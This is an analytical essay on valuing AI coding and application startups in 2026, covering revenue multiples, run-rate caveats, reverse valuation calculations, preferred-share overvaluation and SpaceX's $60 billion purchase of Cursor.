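Most of the run rates come from the companies. Cognition published its own in *Do it all with Devin* (2026) and again when it announced the December round (Cognition, 2026). Harvey's comes from a co-founder's LinkedIn post, according to *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026). Replit disclosed no revenue with its March round (Bacudo, 2026, *Replit raises USD $400m, hits USD $9bn AI valuation*). Its multiple of 19 is an estimate by Asplund (2026) in *Replit passes $500M/year*. Asplund also puts Replit's run rate at $300 million at the end of 2025 and $525 million in April, so the multiple could be anywhere from 17 to 30.

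In *SpaceX x Cursor*, written for the data company PitchBook, Granda (2026) called 30 times revenue "rich but not irrational" for Cursor. One of the comparisons was the funding round Cursor was then negotiating at $50 billion, or 25 times revenue. But that was another price for the same company in the same month, so it is little help in judging whether either price was sensible.

Listed software companies are much cheaper. At the end of 2025 the median one sold for about five times its expected revenue over the next twelve months, and only a handful sold for more than 15 times. Software shares then fell sharply in early 2026. Part of the gap comes from the choice of revenue figure. If Cursor's run rate rose from $0.5 billion to $4 billion over the year to June 2026, by the same percentage each month, the company would have taken in about $1.7 billion over that year, and $60 billion would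 be about 36 times that revenue. If the run rate then doubled over the following year, $60 billion would be about 10 times that year's revenue. The multiple of 10 is the fairest one to compare with the listed companies' five, but it relies on a forecast.

### What a run rate leaves out

A run rate is not contracted revenue, and outside estimates of it often differ. For May 2026, Sacra's profile estimates Cursor's run rate at $4 billion, while press reports put it at $3 billion. SpaceX therefore paid either 15 or 20 times Cursor's run rate. SpaceX's accounts imply a run rate of about $4.6 billion just after the purchase closed in August, which is consistent with either estimate, depending on how fast Cursor grew over the summer.

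Usage-based billing makes a run rate less reliable. Suppose a bank spends $500,000 on coding agents in November to move an old system to a new programming language, then $50,000 a month once the work is finished. The November spending adds $6 million to the seller's run rate, but the bank will pay only $600,000 over the next year. Cognition sells to several large banks and measures use of its Devin agent in units of computing work, so an appraiser should ask how much of each month's revenue came from projects with an end date. Entrepreneur India's *AI Coding Startup Cognition Raises USD 2Bn at USD 48Bn Valuation* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how it arrived at its figure.

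Cognition's growth rate is also hard to determine because it depends on the starting figure. The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* compares the $492 million of May 2026 with $37 million a year earlier, a thirteenfold rise. SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cognition more than doubles valuation in new $1B+ round* (2026) starts from $73 million in June 2025, which makes the rise less than sevenfold. Cognition then bought Windsurf, whose run rate Asplund puts at $82 million in July 2025. If the starting figure includes Windsurf, revenue roughly tripled. All three calculations can be correct, but only the last measures the combined business's growth without counting the revenue added by the purchase.

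Revenue does not always rise as fast as use. Between its September and December rounds, Cognition reported a 95% rise in the number of Devin's pull requests (proposed code changes) merged each day. The run rate rose by about 56%, so revenue per merged pull request fell by about 20%. Cognition also says it made Devin sessions up to 40% more cost-efficient. If customers receive that saving, they may give Devin more work, but each piece of work brings in less revenue. If Cognition keeps the saving, its margin improves, but the run rate does not show it.

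Some companies also count signed contracts that customers have not started paying for, or trial projects that may never become subscriptions. It is better to ask for the amounts billed in each of the last twelve months, split into fixed commitments, extra usage and one-off projects. An appraiser can then estimate how likely each part is to continue.

### Whether investors pay for technology or for growth

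If investors mainly paid for technology, companies that own more of it would have higher multiples. The table compares the four coding companies using the most recent prices given above, except for Cursor, whose price is from April. The growth figures are rough averages.

| Company | Revenue multiple | Monthly growth in run rate | Technology of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition, December 2026 | 56 | 17%, September to December | Agent harness, the Windsurf editor, models built on an open-weight base |
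| Cursor, April 2026 | 22 to 30 | 30%, December to March | Harness, code search, autocomplete, Composer models built on Kimi |
| Lovable, August 2026 | 22 | 5%, May to September | App builder, some models it trained |
| Replit, March 2026 | 19 | 15%, December to April | App builder, hosting service for customers' apps |

Cursor's lower multiple uses The Information's figure of $2.7 billion for March instead of Granda's $2 billion.

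Cognition and Cursor own similar things, and both let customers use models from several suppliers (The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* reports this of Cognition). Yet investors paid about twice as much for each dollar of Cognition's revenue. SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026) explains that Replit runs the apps its customers build. That should make Replit harder to leave than a tool that only writes code, but it had the lowest revenue multiple of the four companies.

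Following one company over time avoids some of the problems with comparing different ones. Lovable's run rate doubled from $100 million to $200 million between July and November 2025, and investors paid 33 times revenue in December. Sacra's *Lovable* estimates that growth had slowed to 20% over the four months to September 2026. By August the multiple had fallen to 22, even though Lovable had trained its own models by then, according to CFi.CN's *Lovable估值翻倍至133亿美元 最新融资4亿美元* (2026). Cursor's multiple fell from 29, a month after its first Composer model, to 25 in the round it was negotiating in April, weeks after the much stronger Composer 2.

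Multiples seem to follow growth more than technology, but only loosely. Cursor was growing faster in the spring than Cognition was in the autumn, and Replit was growing about as fast, yet both had far lower multiples. One possible reason is that Cognition and Harvey sell mainly to large organisations, which pay more and leave less often. Harvey's run rate grew by only about 9% a month between the end of 2025 and September, but its investors paid 39 times revenue. Replit and Lovable sell to many individuals and small businesses, and Cursor was losing money on its individual accounts. Five companies priced in different months are too few to tell this explanation from others, such as investors becoming more eager during the year.

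An appraiser should therefore not assume that a high multiple means investors have found strong defensibility.

### From revenue to profit

A price of 15 times revenue is 20 times gross profit if the gross margin is 75%, but 75 times gross profit if the margin is 20%. Margins can therefore change which of two companies is more expensive. Harvey is valued at 39 times revenue and Lovable at 22, but Lovable may be the more expensive relative to gross profit. Its investors paid about 63 times gross profit if its gross margin was still the 35% that the press reported in 2025. Harvey's investors paid about 52 times if its margin was 75%, an invented but plausible figure for expensive legal software.

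This calculation isn't useful for Cursor in April 2026, because its gross margin was barely above zero. At a 2% margin, for example, 30 times revenue would be 1,500 times gross profit. A buyer paying that much must expect the margin to rise a great deal, so it is better to start from the price and calculate the future profit needed to justify it.

### Working backwards from $60 billion

Suppose a buyer pays $60 billion and wants a return of 15% a year. If the company pays no dividends and issues no new shares, it must be worth 60 × 1.15⁵, or about $121 billion, after five years. Suppose companies of its kind then sell for 25 times annual profit. It needs $4.8 billion of profit. With a net margin of 20%, meaning that 20% of revenue remains after all costs and taxes, it needs revenue of about $24 billion. In general,

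revenue needed = price × (1 + yearly return)^years / (profit multiple × net margin)

A company with a revenue run rate of $4 billion must grow about 43% a year to reach $24 billion in five years. If its net margin is 10%, it needs $48 billion, which means growing about 65% a year.

The calculation assumes that after five years the company has a 20% net margin and sells for 25 times profit. That is five times revenue, about the same as the median listed software company at the end of 2025. The calculation therefore assumes very fast growth for five years, followed by a fairly ordinary valuation for a software company.

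Growth of 43% a year from this size is rare but has happened. Google and Facebook each grew by about 49% a year over five years, Google from $3.2 billion of revenue in 2004 to $23.7 billion in 2009, and Facebook from $3.7 billion in 2011 to $27.6 billion in 2016. Salesforce, a more typical software success, grew by about 27% a year from a similar starting point. Demand for AI has also made older records a poor guide, since Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $4 billion to $65 billion in roughly a year. But Google and Facebook could serve another user for almost nothing, and both had net margins well above 20% by the end of those periods.

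The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their starting values.

| Input | Starting value | Easier case | Revenue and growth needed | Harder case | Revenue and growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly return | 15% | 10% | $19 billion, 37% | 25% | $37 billion, 56% |
| Profit multiple | 25 | 35 | $17 billion, 34% | 15 | $40 billion, 59% |
| Net margin | 20% | 30% | $16 billion, 32% | 5% | $97 billion, 89% |
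| Chance of total failure | 0 | 0 | $24 billion, 43% | 50% | $48 billion, 65% |
| Run rate today | $4 billion | $4.6 billion | $24 billion, 39% | $3 billion | $24 billion, 52% |

Net margin matters most because its plausible range is much wider than that of the profit multiple, though halving either would have the same effect. A successful software company can keep 30% of its revenue as profit, while a company that resells tokens in a competitive market may keep almost nothing.

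Small changes in gross margin can have a large effect on net margin. Suppose research, sales and administration take 30% of revenue and the company pays 21% tax on what is left.

| Gross margin | Net margin | Revenue needed | Yearly growth from $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 36% | $14 billion | 28% |
| 65% | 28% | $17 billion | 34% |
| 55% | 20% | $24 billion | 44% |
| 45% | 12% | $41 billion | 59% |
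| 35% | 4% | $122 billion | 98% |

A fall in gross margin from 75% to 65% raises the revenue the company needs by about $4 billion, while a fall from 45% to 35% raises it by more than $80 billion. At 30%, the company makes no profit, so no amount of revenue is enough. An appraiser who has time to check only one assumption should check how the company expects to reach a gross margin of at least 50%, and whether customers and suppliers would let it keep that much.

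Churn makes the growth harder to achieve. At 3% monthly churn, a company loses about 31% of its opening revenue over a year, so to grow by 43% it has to add new revenue equal to 74% of what it started with.

Unlike the other inputs, the chance of failure changes what the company must be worth if it succeeds. If the shares have a 50% chance of becoming worthless, the successful outcome must be worth $241 billion instead of $121 billion for the average to stay the same. Failure is rarely total, since another company may want the product or the staff. But even if failure meant a sale for $20 billion, success would still have to be worth $221 billion. Venture investors often ask for returns of 25% or more because they expect many of their companies to fail, so an appraiser who uses both a high return and a high chance of failure may count the same risk twice.

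### Applying the calculation to the other companies

Multiplying a company's current revenue multiple by 0.4 gives roughly how many times larger its revenue must be in five years. This assumes that investors require a 15% annual return and that the company will then have a 20% net margin and be valued at 25 times profit. The calculation is a quick way to compare prices.

| Company | Revenue multiple | Required rise in revenue | Revenue needed | Yearly growth |
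|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 56 | 22-fold | $31 billion | 86% |
| Harvey | 39 | 16-fold | $6.2 billion | 73% |
| Lovable | 22 | 9-fold | $5.4 billion | 55% |
| Replit | 19 | 8-fold | $3.6 billion | 50% |
| Cursor, June 2026 | 15 | 6-fold | $24 billion | 43% |

The 86% annual growth Cognition needs is less extreme than it looks, because the company is growing so fast now. If it kept up its recent 17% a month for one more year, its run rate would reach about $9 billion, and it would then need only 36% a year for the next four years. If growth slowed to 5% a month, as Lovable's seems to have done, the run rate would be about $2.5 billion after a year, and Cognition would need 88% a year from then on. An investor who waited a year would therefore know far more, but the price might have tripled by then, as it did between May and December.

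At the prices above, Cursor, Cognition, Lovable and Replit were together worth about $160 billion. On the same assumptions, they would need about $64 billion of combined revenue in five years. By Rojas's figures, enterprises paid coding companies outside the top two about $10 billion in 2026, less than a sixth of that.

The comparison is rough, since Lovable and Replit also sell to people who can't program, and individual developers buy Cursor. The market could also grow several times over if agents take on more of the work that companies now pay programmers to do. But the four companies compete with one another and with the model suppliers. Each company's price may look reasonable if it wins most of the market, although at most one of them can do so.

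### What the headline valuation counts

Reported valuations price every share like the newest ones. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured how much this overstates the value of 135 US private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They used the companies' legal filings to find out what each class of share was entitled to, then estimated the value of each class separately. Reported valuations were on average 48% above their fair value estimates, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100%. After the correction, 65 of the 135 were worth less than $1 billion.

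To see where the difference comes from, take the company from the first section, which sold 10 million new shares at $20 each and now has 100 million shares, for a reported valuation of $2 billion. Suppose it will later sell for either $500 million or $3.6 billion, with equal probability. If it sells for $3.6 billion, every share receives $36. If it sells for $500 million, the new investors take back their $20 a share, $200 million in total, and the other 90 million shares split the remaining $300 million, or $3.33 each.

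The new shares will pay $28 on average, so $20 is a fair price if investors want a 40% gain by the time of the sale. The other shares will pay $19.67 on average, so they are worth about $14 today by the same standard. Together, these values make the whole company worth about $1.46 billion, so the reported $2 billion valuation is 37% too high.

Some investors also negotiate stronger protection. When the payments company Square raised money in 2014 at a reported valuation of $6 billion, it promised the new investors extra shares if a stock market listing did not give them a 20% gain. Gornall and Strebulaev put Square's fair value at about $2.2 billion. Square listed in 2015 at $9 a share, below the $15.46 those investors had paid, so it had to give them the extra shares.

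An overvaluation of 48% means that fair value is about two thirds of the reported figure. The same gap can't be assumed for every wrapper company, because it depends on the terms, which are mostly private, and on how much the protected investors put in. Cursor's November 2025 investors paid $2.3 billion for about 8% of the company. With ordinary money-back protection, a later sale for $10 billion would have given them $2.3 billion instead of about $0.8 billion, and left everyone else with $7.7 billion instead of $9.2 billion. That is a substantial loss for the employees, but much smaller than in the $500 million sale above. Companies that investors are competing to fund can probably also refuse the harshest terms.

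SpaceX paid $60 billion for all of Cursor, so that price does not have this problem. Cognition's multiple of 56 and Cursor's multiple of 15 therefore measure slightly different things, and the true gap is somewhat smaller than it appears.

The investors who set a new price may already own shares that rise in value with it. At least four of the five firms that led Cognition's December round had already invested by September. Menlo Ventures led the round announced in Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026), and it had jointly led the December 2025 round, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding startup Lovable raises $330M round backed by Nvidia* (2025). The price is better evidence when a firm with no earlier stake leads the round, as in Cognition's September round, where Andreessen Horowitz and Accel were both new. Still, existing investors know the company best, and they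 did put in new money.

### The investors' defence

Venture investors can accept most of these criticisms and still defend what they paid. They buy shares in many companies and expect most of them to disappoint. They can lose only what they invested in a failure, but a success can return a hundred times the investment, so one large success can make up for all the failures. On this view, investing in a particular wrapper company can be reasonable even if the company will probably not justify its price.

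Cursor's funding rounds show how strong this argument can be. The table compares the valuations in Sacra's profile with SpaceX's $60 billion, after allowing for the shares Cursor sold in later rounds. It leaves out new shares for employees, which would lower the returns a little.

| Round | Valuation | Value of each dollar at the sale | Equal investments that could fail completely |
|---|---|---|---|
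| August 2024 | $400 million | About $120 | 119 |
| December 2024 | $2.5 billion | About $20 | 19 |
| June 2025 | $9.9 billion | About $5.60 | 4 |
| November 2025 | $29.3 billion | About $2 | 1 |

An investor who put equal amounts into Cursor and each of 119 worthless companies in August 2024 would have got all the money back within two years. At that price, an investor who thought Cursor had a 95% chance of failure could still have been right to buy. Investors who bought in November 2025 doubled their money in nine months, but a single equal investment that failed completely would have wiped out that gain.

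The defence therefore weakens as the price rises, because the possible gain shrinks while the possible loss stays at 100%. If a success multiplies the investment by *X* and a failure returns nothing, the investment earns the required return only if

chance of success ≥ (1 + yearly return)^years / *X*

An investment that returns 15% a year for five years about doubles. If every other outcome returns nothing, a hundredfold success therefore needs a 2% chance, a tenfold success needs 20%, and a fourfold success needs 50%. At Cognition's current price, a tenfold return requires the company to be worth $780 billion, or more if it issues new shares. Someone who defends that price by saying that venture capital depends on rare successes should be able to explain why Cognition has at least a 20% chance of becoming one.

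Spreading money across a portfolio doesn't raise the average return of the companies in it. If their shares cost, on average, twice what they are worth, buying shares in fifty companies only makes the loss more predictable. Diversifying does make an investor less likely to miss the one company that succeeds, which is a good reason to hold several small stakes when nobody can identify the winner early.

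Several firms have spread their investments across wrapper companies. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Cursor, Cognition, Replit and Harvey, and Accel in Cursor, Cognition and Lovable. Such a firm can do well whichever of its coding companies wins, provided it bought early enough. But these holdings give less protection than fifty unrelated businesses would, because the same event could hurt them all at once. For example, a supplier that doubled the usage allowance on its $200 coding plan would put pressure on every independent coding assistant in the same week.

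The argument also does not help people who hold only one of these companies. An engineer who takes a lower salary for Cognition shares does not have 119 other investments. An acquirer is in a similar position because it puts the whole price into one company and cannot make up a loss with another startup's success.

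## Comparing the valuation with what buyers paid and got

An acquirer may still gain something from a company that no other owner could. A company's standalone value is the value of the cash it can earn by itself. Its strategic value is what it would add to a particular buyer, which may be much more.

Suppose a wrapper company can make $100 million a year in profit on its own, and similar companies sell for 15 times annual profit, so its standalone value is $1.5 billion. A model supplier that bought it could save $60 million a year by running the wrapper's requests on the supplier's own computers, and earn another $40 million a year by selling other products to the wrapper's users. The company is worth $3 billion to that buyer. A second buyer could gain only $40 million a year beyond the company's own profit, so it would pay at most $2.1 billion.

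If both bid, the price should end just above $2.1 billion, where the second buyer drops out. If the second buyer loses interest, the first only has to offer a little more than the owners could get by staying independent. The sale price therefore depends heavily on the seller's alternatives. A company could sell for $2.1 billion whether it is worth $1.5 billion on its own or close to nothing, as long as two buyers want it for their own reasons.

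### Jasper after ChatGPT

Jasper sold a writing tool for marketers that ran largely on OpenAI's GPT-3. In October 2022 it raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, about 20 times the revenue it expected that year. A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT for free. CRV argues that Jasper could no longer justify charging extra for much the same ability.

Outside estimates suggest that Jasper's revenue grew by 60% in the year after a supplier entered its market, then fell by more than half. They put revenue at about $75 million in 2022, $120 million in 2023 and $55 million in 2024, but Jasper does not publish its accounts and the estimates could be well off. There were signs of trouble before the fall. By September 2023, Jasper had laid off staff, replaced its chief executive and cut the internal value of its shares by about 20%, according to The Information. In 2025 it was still independent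 and sold mainly to the marketing departments of large companies.

Jasper has not been sold, so its loss of value can only be estimated. The median listed software company was valued at five times revenue at the end of 2025. At that multiple, $55 million of revenue would make Jasper worth $275 million, 82% less than its 2022 valuation. If the 2022 investors had the usual right to get their money back first, a sale at that price would return their $125 million and leave $150 million for everyone else, whose shares had a reported value of about $1.4 billion in 2022.

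Jasper's strategic value probably fell too. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Google and Canva had all added AI writing to their own products, so the most likely buyers had little reason to pay for Jasper's.

### Windsurf's two buyers

Windsurf's break-up helps an appraiser because different buyers paid for different parts of the company. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in 2024, and OpenAI planned to buy it for about $3 billion in 2025. Press reports attributed the deal's failure partly to Microsoft, whose contract with OpenAI might have given it access to Windsurf's technology.

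OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate ran out in July. On 11 July Google announced that it had hired Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff, about 40 people in total. Google paid $2.4 billion for the hires and a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology, and bought no shares. Three days later, Cognition agreed to buy the rest of the company, reportedly for about $250 million. Cognition got the product, the name, the code, more than 350 business customers, a revenue run rate of $82 million and over 200 employees.

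TechCrunch reported that about half of Google's payment went to Windsurf's investors, who had put in about $243 million. The other half went to the people Google hired, much of it to the two founders. Many employees who stayed behind, especially recent hires, got nothing from Google's deal. Cognition promised all of them a share of its own payment and let their stock awards vest immediately. Three weeks later it laid off 30 of them and offered the rest nine months' pay to leave.

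Google therefore paid almost ten times as much for 40 people and a licence as Cognition paid for the business. The $250 million probably understates what the business was worth, since Cognition bought it over a weekend from a company that had just lost its leaders and could not easily wait for a better offer. Windsurf supplied more than half of the combined company's run rate of about $155 million, and in September investors valued the combined company at $10.2 billion. But even if Cognition had paid three times as much, most of the money in the break-up would still have gone to the team and the licence.

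A wrapper company can therefore give investors a good return even though few buyers want its existing product. This is less comfortable for employees. In an ordinary sale, contracts determine what each share receives, but a buyer that hires people instead of buying the company decides whom to pay.

### What SpaceX wanted from Cursor

On 21 April 2026 SpaceX announced that it could buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* (2026), Cursor had been about to close a $2 billion funding round at a $50 billion valuation. Cursor therefore had a good alternative to selling, unlike what was left of Windsurf.

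Tunguz (2026) describes the $10 billion as the cost of a call option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price. SpaceX would pay at least $10 billion either way, so buying Cursor made sense if owning it was worth at least $50 billion more to SpaceX than the joint work alone. Granda expected the decision to depend on whether the companies could train a coding model as good as those behind Claude Code and Codex.

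SpaceX had plenty of computers but few developers using its models. Tunguz reports that xAI's models processed almost 6 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter in November 2025 but only 0.6 trillion a week by April. Cursor had more than a million daily users but too little computing power to train the models it wanted.

SpaceX also wanted the data those users produce. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus said coding produces structured information and quick feedback, which are useful for training. Elon Musk said on X that newer versions of Grok had improved after training on "a lot" of Cursor data. Morningstar's note to investors, *SpaceX*, emphasized the staff more than the data, since they could quickly start refining Grok for coding. xAI needed them because, as Granda notes, many of its founders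 had recently left.

The April partnership already gave SpaceX some of each. Nordqvist writes that Cursor contributed staff, datasets, prompts and software to the joint training. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 came out before the purchase closed, so they are evidence of what SpaceX could have had from the partnership alone for $10 billion. SpaceX paid the other $50 billion for Cursor's revenue, lasting control of its data and product, and the assurance that no competitor could buy the company.

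### What $60 billion in shares was worth

SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June at $135 a share and signed the merger agreement four days later. *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals* (Soni and Sophia, 2026) reports that SpaceX would have owed $10 billion if the deal had collapsed under certain conditions, or $4 billion if competition authorities had blocked it. The agreement fixed the price in dollars and based the number of shares on SpaceX's average price over the seven trading days before closing, so a lower share price meant SpaceX had to issue more shares.

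The table shows how many shares $60 billion would have required at different prices, and what they would have added to the 13.18 billion shares outstanding in late July.

| SpaceX share price | Shares needed | Increase in total shares |
|---|---|---|
| $211, on the day of the agreement | 284 million | 2.2% |
| $135, at the stock market listing | 444 million | 3.4% |
| About $105, in early August | 571 million | 4.3% |
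| $62, Morningstar's estimate of fair value | 968 million | 7.3% |

On the day of the agreement, the investor Bill Ackman pointed out that SpaceX's high valuation let it buy Cursor for a smaller share of the company. That advantage had shrunk by early August, when Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's shares had fallen roughly 50% from their peak. They recovered somewhat before the deal closed on 14 August. According to Nordqvist, SpaceX allocated 391 million shares to Cursor's shareholders and holders of vested awards, and took over about 73 million unvested awards and options. The total of about 465 million implies an average share price of around $130. The purchase therefore took over 60% more shares than it would have on the day of the agreement.

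Whether SpaceX really paid $60 billion depends on what its shares were worth. At Morningstar's estimate of $62 a share, the 465 million shares were worth about $29 billion. Morningstar called the purchase roughly value-neutral in June, when 284 million shares, worth about $18 billion by its estimate, would have covered the $60 billion price. That assessment is consistent with Cursor being worth far less than $60 billion to SpaceX.

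This also affects the choice SpaceX faced in June between buying Cursor and walking away. On Morningstar's estimate, buying would have cost existing shareholders only about $8 billion more, if SpaceX had to pay the $10 billion fee for walking away in cash. Tully (2026), in *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing*, warned before the listing that SpaceX might use "vastly overvalued shares as currency". If the shares were overvalued, SpaceX's existing shareholders were better off paying with them than with cash, while Cursor's owners took on the risk that the shares would later fall.

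The market price is still better evidence than one analyst's estimate, because holders can sell shares at that price, at least in small amounts. SpaceX sold about 556 million shares at its listing, or 4% of the company, and Cursor's holders received about 70% as many. If those holders had all sold at once, the price would probably have dropped sharply. By 30 November, when the stock closed at $137.92, the shares of those who hadn't sold were worth slightly more than the $60 billion price implied.

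Ehsan reports a purchase price of $42.5 billion under US accounting rules, plus $23.4 billion in equity awards that depend on employees' future service. Together, these exceed $60 billion, probably because accountants value the shares at their price on the closing day and value the options separately.

The second figure is more than a third of the total and too large to consist only of the unvested awards SpaceX took over. Even at SpaceX's highest share price, about $226, the 73 million awards and options would have been worth less than $17 billion. The rest is probably new awards, or shares that founders and staff received at closing but lose if they leave early. As with Windsurf, much of the money went towards getting particular people to work for the buyer.

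Accountants divide a purchase price between assets they can identify, such as technology and customer relationships, and goodwill, which is the remainder. At the end of January, Cursor had $3.1 billion in assets, mostly cash, and $550 million in liabilities, so its net assets account for about $2.6 billion of the $42.5 billion price. Technology, customer relationships and goodwill have to account for nearly all of the other $40 billion, and SpaceX said in its prospectus that it expected most of the price to be goodwill.

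A large goodwill figure means that most of the price was for things accountants can't value separately, including trained staff and the savings SpaceX hopes for, so it does not prove that SpaceX overpaid. A company has to write goodwill down if the business unit that holds it becomes worth less than its recorded value. But if SpaceX assigns Cursor's goodwill to its whole AI business, growth elsewhere in that business could hide a disappointing result at Cursor.

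### Whether SpaceX made a good purchase

Granda's main criticism was that SpaceX would not have needed an outside team to train coding models on its computers if xAI had been competitive. On this view, buying Cursor was another large payment in an attempt to catch up, after $13 billion of spending on chips and data centres in 2025, and the money might have earned more in rockets and satellites. Granda also argued that Cursor's strongest protection was the choice of models it offered users, which a purchase by SpaceX would probably end.

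The last prediction has only partly come true. Cursor still offers other suppliers' models, including OpenAI's, but newer customers pay extra for them. Granda's argument about xAI's weakness is correct, but it doesn't show that the price was too high. Weakness can be a reason to pay more, because a company that is behind in models gains more from a good coding team than one that is ahead.

The case for the deal is that each company had what the other lacked. Matt Britzman, an analyst at the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, told Reuters that Cursor had built impressive coding models for their cost. Asplund compares the purchase to SpaceX's approach to rockets, where owning every stage of production helped lower launch costs. Cursor could stop paying other suppliers for much of its model use, and Grok would have a product that developers already work in.

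The saving may be smaller than it looks. Soni and Sophia report that SpaceX leases data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google for about $26 billion a year in total. SpaceX can end both leases with 90 days' notice if Cursor needs the capacity, but it would lose the rent. The saving is therefore the difference between what Cursor would have paid suppliers and what SpaceX could have charged someone else for the same computers.

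By a rough calculation, about $38 billion of the $60 billion may have depended on strategic value. Suppose Cursor by itself could reach $12 billion of revenue in five years with a 15% net margin. At 25 times profit, it would then be worth $45 billion, or about $22 billion today to a buyer who wants a 15% annual return. SpaceX would have to gain the remaining $38 billion from better models, cheaper computing or sales of its other products. That is more than Cursor's valuation the previous November, but only 2% of SpaceX's market value of about $1.87 trillion at the end of November 2026.

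A gain of 2% is plausible but almost impossible to confirm. On the morning SpaceX announced the agreement, its market value rose by about $247 billion, four times Cursor's price. When the market value moves that much, we can't tell from the share price whether the purchase was a good one.

The revenue so far is encouraging but limited. Cursor brought in $608 million between closing and the end of September, about 8% of the AI segment's $7.56 billion for the quarter. Gerut reports that the segment took in $2.56 billion the quarter before, so Cursor accounts for only about an eighth of the increase. Cursor's shareholders received about 2.9% of SpaceX, based on the 13.58 billion shares listed in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the third quarter. Cursor contributed 4.2% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, even though it was included for only about half of it. SpaceX's shareholders did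 well by that measure, but revenue is a poor way to judge the deal because Cursor was barely covering its direct costs in the spring.

The sellers' result is much clearer. They made a large gain without anyone having to show that Cursor could earn profits worth $60 billion on its own.

### Other sales and failures

Smaller sales in 2025 also depended on what the buyer could add. Wix, which sells website-building software, bought Base44 in June 2025 for about $80 million plus later payments tied to results. Base44, which let people build apps by describing them, was six months old, had one founder and was already slightly profitable. By November, Wix expected Base44's run rate to reach at least $50 million by the end of the year. Wix could advertise the product to a large existing audience, but the advertising and the cost of model use reduced Wix's own margins.

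Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, agreed in September 2025 to buy Sana, a Swedish maker of AI assistants and training software, for about $1.1 billion. Investors had valued Sana at about $500 million a year earlier. In December Meta agreed to buy Manus, whose general-purpose agent ran largely on Anthropic's Claude, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Manus had been valued at about $500 million that spring. An agreed price can still depend on a government's approval. Chinese authorities began reviewing the Manus deal in January 2026 because its developers had started the company in China.

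Builder.ai, a British app development company, became insolvent in May 2025 after raising more than $450 million at a reported valuation above $1 billion. Its 2024 revenue was about $55 million, not the $220 million it had told investors, and a lender seized most of its cash. Builder.ai relied heavily on human programmers, so it was not a typical wrapper company, and its failure had little to do with model suppliers. Comparing its reported revenue with customers' actual payments would have been more useful to an appraiser than studying only the threat from OpenAI.

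### Failure rates and famous cases

Most of the failure rates that people cite are unusable. CRV writes that AI companies made up nearly 16% of all startup closures in 2025, but gives no source. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how often AI companies fail, because that also depends on how many startups are AI companies. They closed at the same rate as other startups if they were also 16% of all startups, but less than a third as often if they were 40%. Another widely repeated figure, from an MIT project in 2025, is that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots brought no measurable return. It covers customers' projects, not the survival of the companies that sold the software.

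The evidence is better for venture capital in general. The investment firm Correlation Ventures examined more than 21,000 US financings from 2004 to 2013. About 65% returned less than the money invested, and about 4% returned at least ten times as much. These figures include companies at every stage and predate wrapper companies, so they are only a starting point. But an investor who needs a 20% chance of a tenfold return should have specific reasons to think a company is five times as likely as the average financing to produce one.

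Famous cases are a poor guide to how often AI wrapper companies fail, because people remember them for being extreme. Simply Wall St's *SpaceX (SPCX) Takes Over A $60 Billion Coding Startup* (2026) calls the Cursor purchase the second-largest acquisition of a venture-backed company on record. Jasper is famous because few AI companies have lost their advantage so soon after a large funding round. The press rarely covers a wrapper company that grows slowly for six years and then sells for a little more than it raised.

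Published sale prices have a similar bias, because sellers are happier to announce high prices than low ones. Suppose ten wrapper companies are sold, two for $1 billion each and eight for $20 million each, and only the two expensive ones publish their prices. The average published price is $1 billion, while the average for all ten is $216 million. Sana and Manus both sold for at least twice their previous valuations, but a company that sold for half of its last valuation would have had good reason to keep the terms private.

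It is also too easy to explain results in hindsight. CRV attributes the different results of Jasper and Cursor to what each built around the same models. That may be right, but the companies also differed in when their suppliers began competing with them, who their customers were, and how much their products improved as the models did. Two cases aren't enough to tell which difference mattered most.

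An appraiser can reduce bias by choosing the companies before looking at their results. For example, the appraiser could list every AI application company that raised money at a valuation above $1 billion in 2023 and find out what happened to each. Companies that are still private have to stay in the count. If three of 50 companies had sold at a profit, two had failed and 45 were still private, the failure rate so far would be 4%. Leaving out the private companies would raise it to 40%. Neither figure would be the final failure rate, since some of the 45 might still be operating on money they raised years ago, and their last valuations would not show it.
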